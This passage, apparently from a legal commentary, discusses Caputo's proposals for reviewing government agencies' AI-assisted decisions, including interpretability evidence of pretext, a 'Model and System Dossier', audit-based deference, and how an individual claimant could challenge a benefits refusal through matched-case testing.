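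For example, he speculates that interpretability might show whether a model really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public, or whether its internal activity matched a pattern associated with pretext. Current techniques give only limited insight into large models, and experts disagree about when the results are meaningful. A court would also need to know how often a supposed sign of pretext appeared in honest decisions, and the lack of such an error rate counted against Semrau's brain scans.

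Caputo overstates the contrast when he calls human minds "true black boxes", because courts can sometimes find good outside evidence of officials' real reasons, as in *Foster* and the census case.

Caputo's main proposal, which does not depend on future research, is that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe what the system decides, how closely people review its output, where its training data came from, and how often it makes mistakes, overall and for different groups. It would also record attempts to make the system fail, the explanations the system can produce and their known weaknesses, a log of changes, and the officials responsible. A system that recommends denying disability benefits would need a much fuller dossier than one that sorts the post. Caputo also wants agencies to check an AI's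 explanations against how the system behaves in similar cases, so the results of these matched-case tests would belong in the dossier.

Under the standard Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier and had tested and monitored the system, and independent auditors had confirmed this. He prefers this to asking agencies for an ordinary explanation of each AI output, because an agency could give a convincing explanation without knowing what produced the output. The auditors might be units inside the agency, inspectors general (who investigate federal agencies), or the Government Accountability Office (which audits the government for Congress). Caputo admits that his plan fails if audits become more expensive as fast as the systems become more complex, because the dossier would then only add paperwork.

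This standard works better for faults that affect many people than for a single refusal. The auditors might find that the municipality's model decides 98% of claims correctly, and Parent A's claim could be among the other 2%. Caputo would let her overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, but she could hardly do so without access to the model and someone to run the tests. An appeal body could make this much easier by ordering a matched-case test on her file, which would need only a few thousand runs. If the provider objected that the model was a trade secret, Caputo would let the court and, where appropriate, her experts see the details in confidence. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights.
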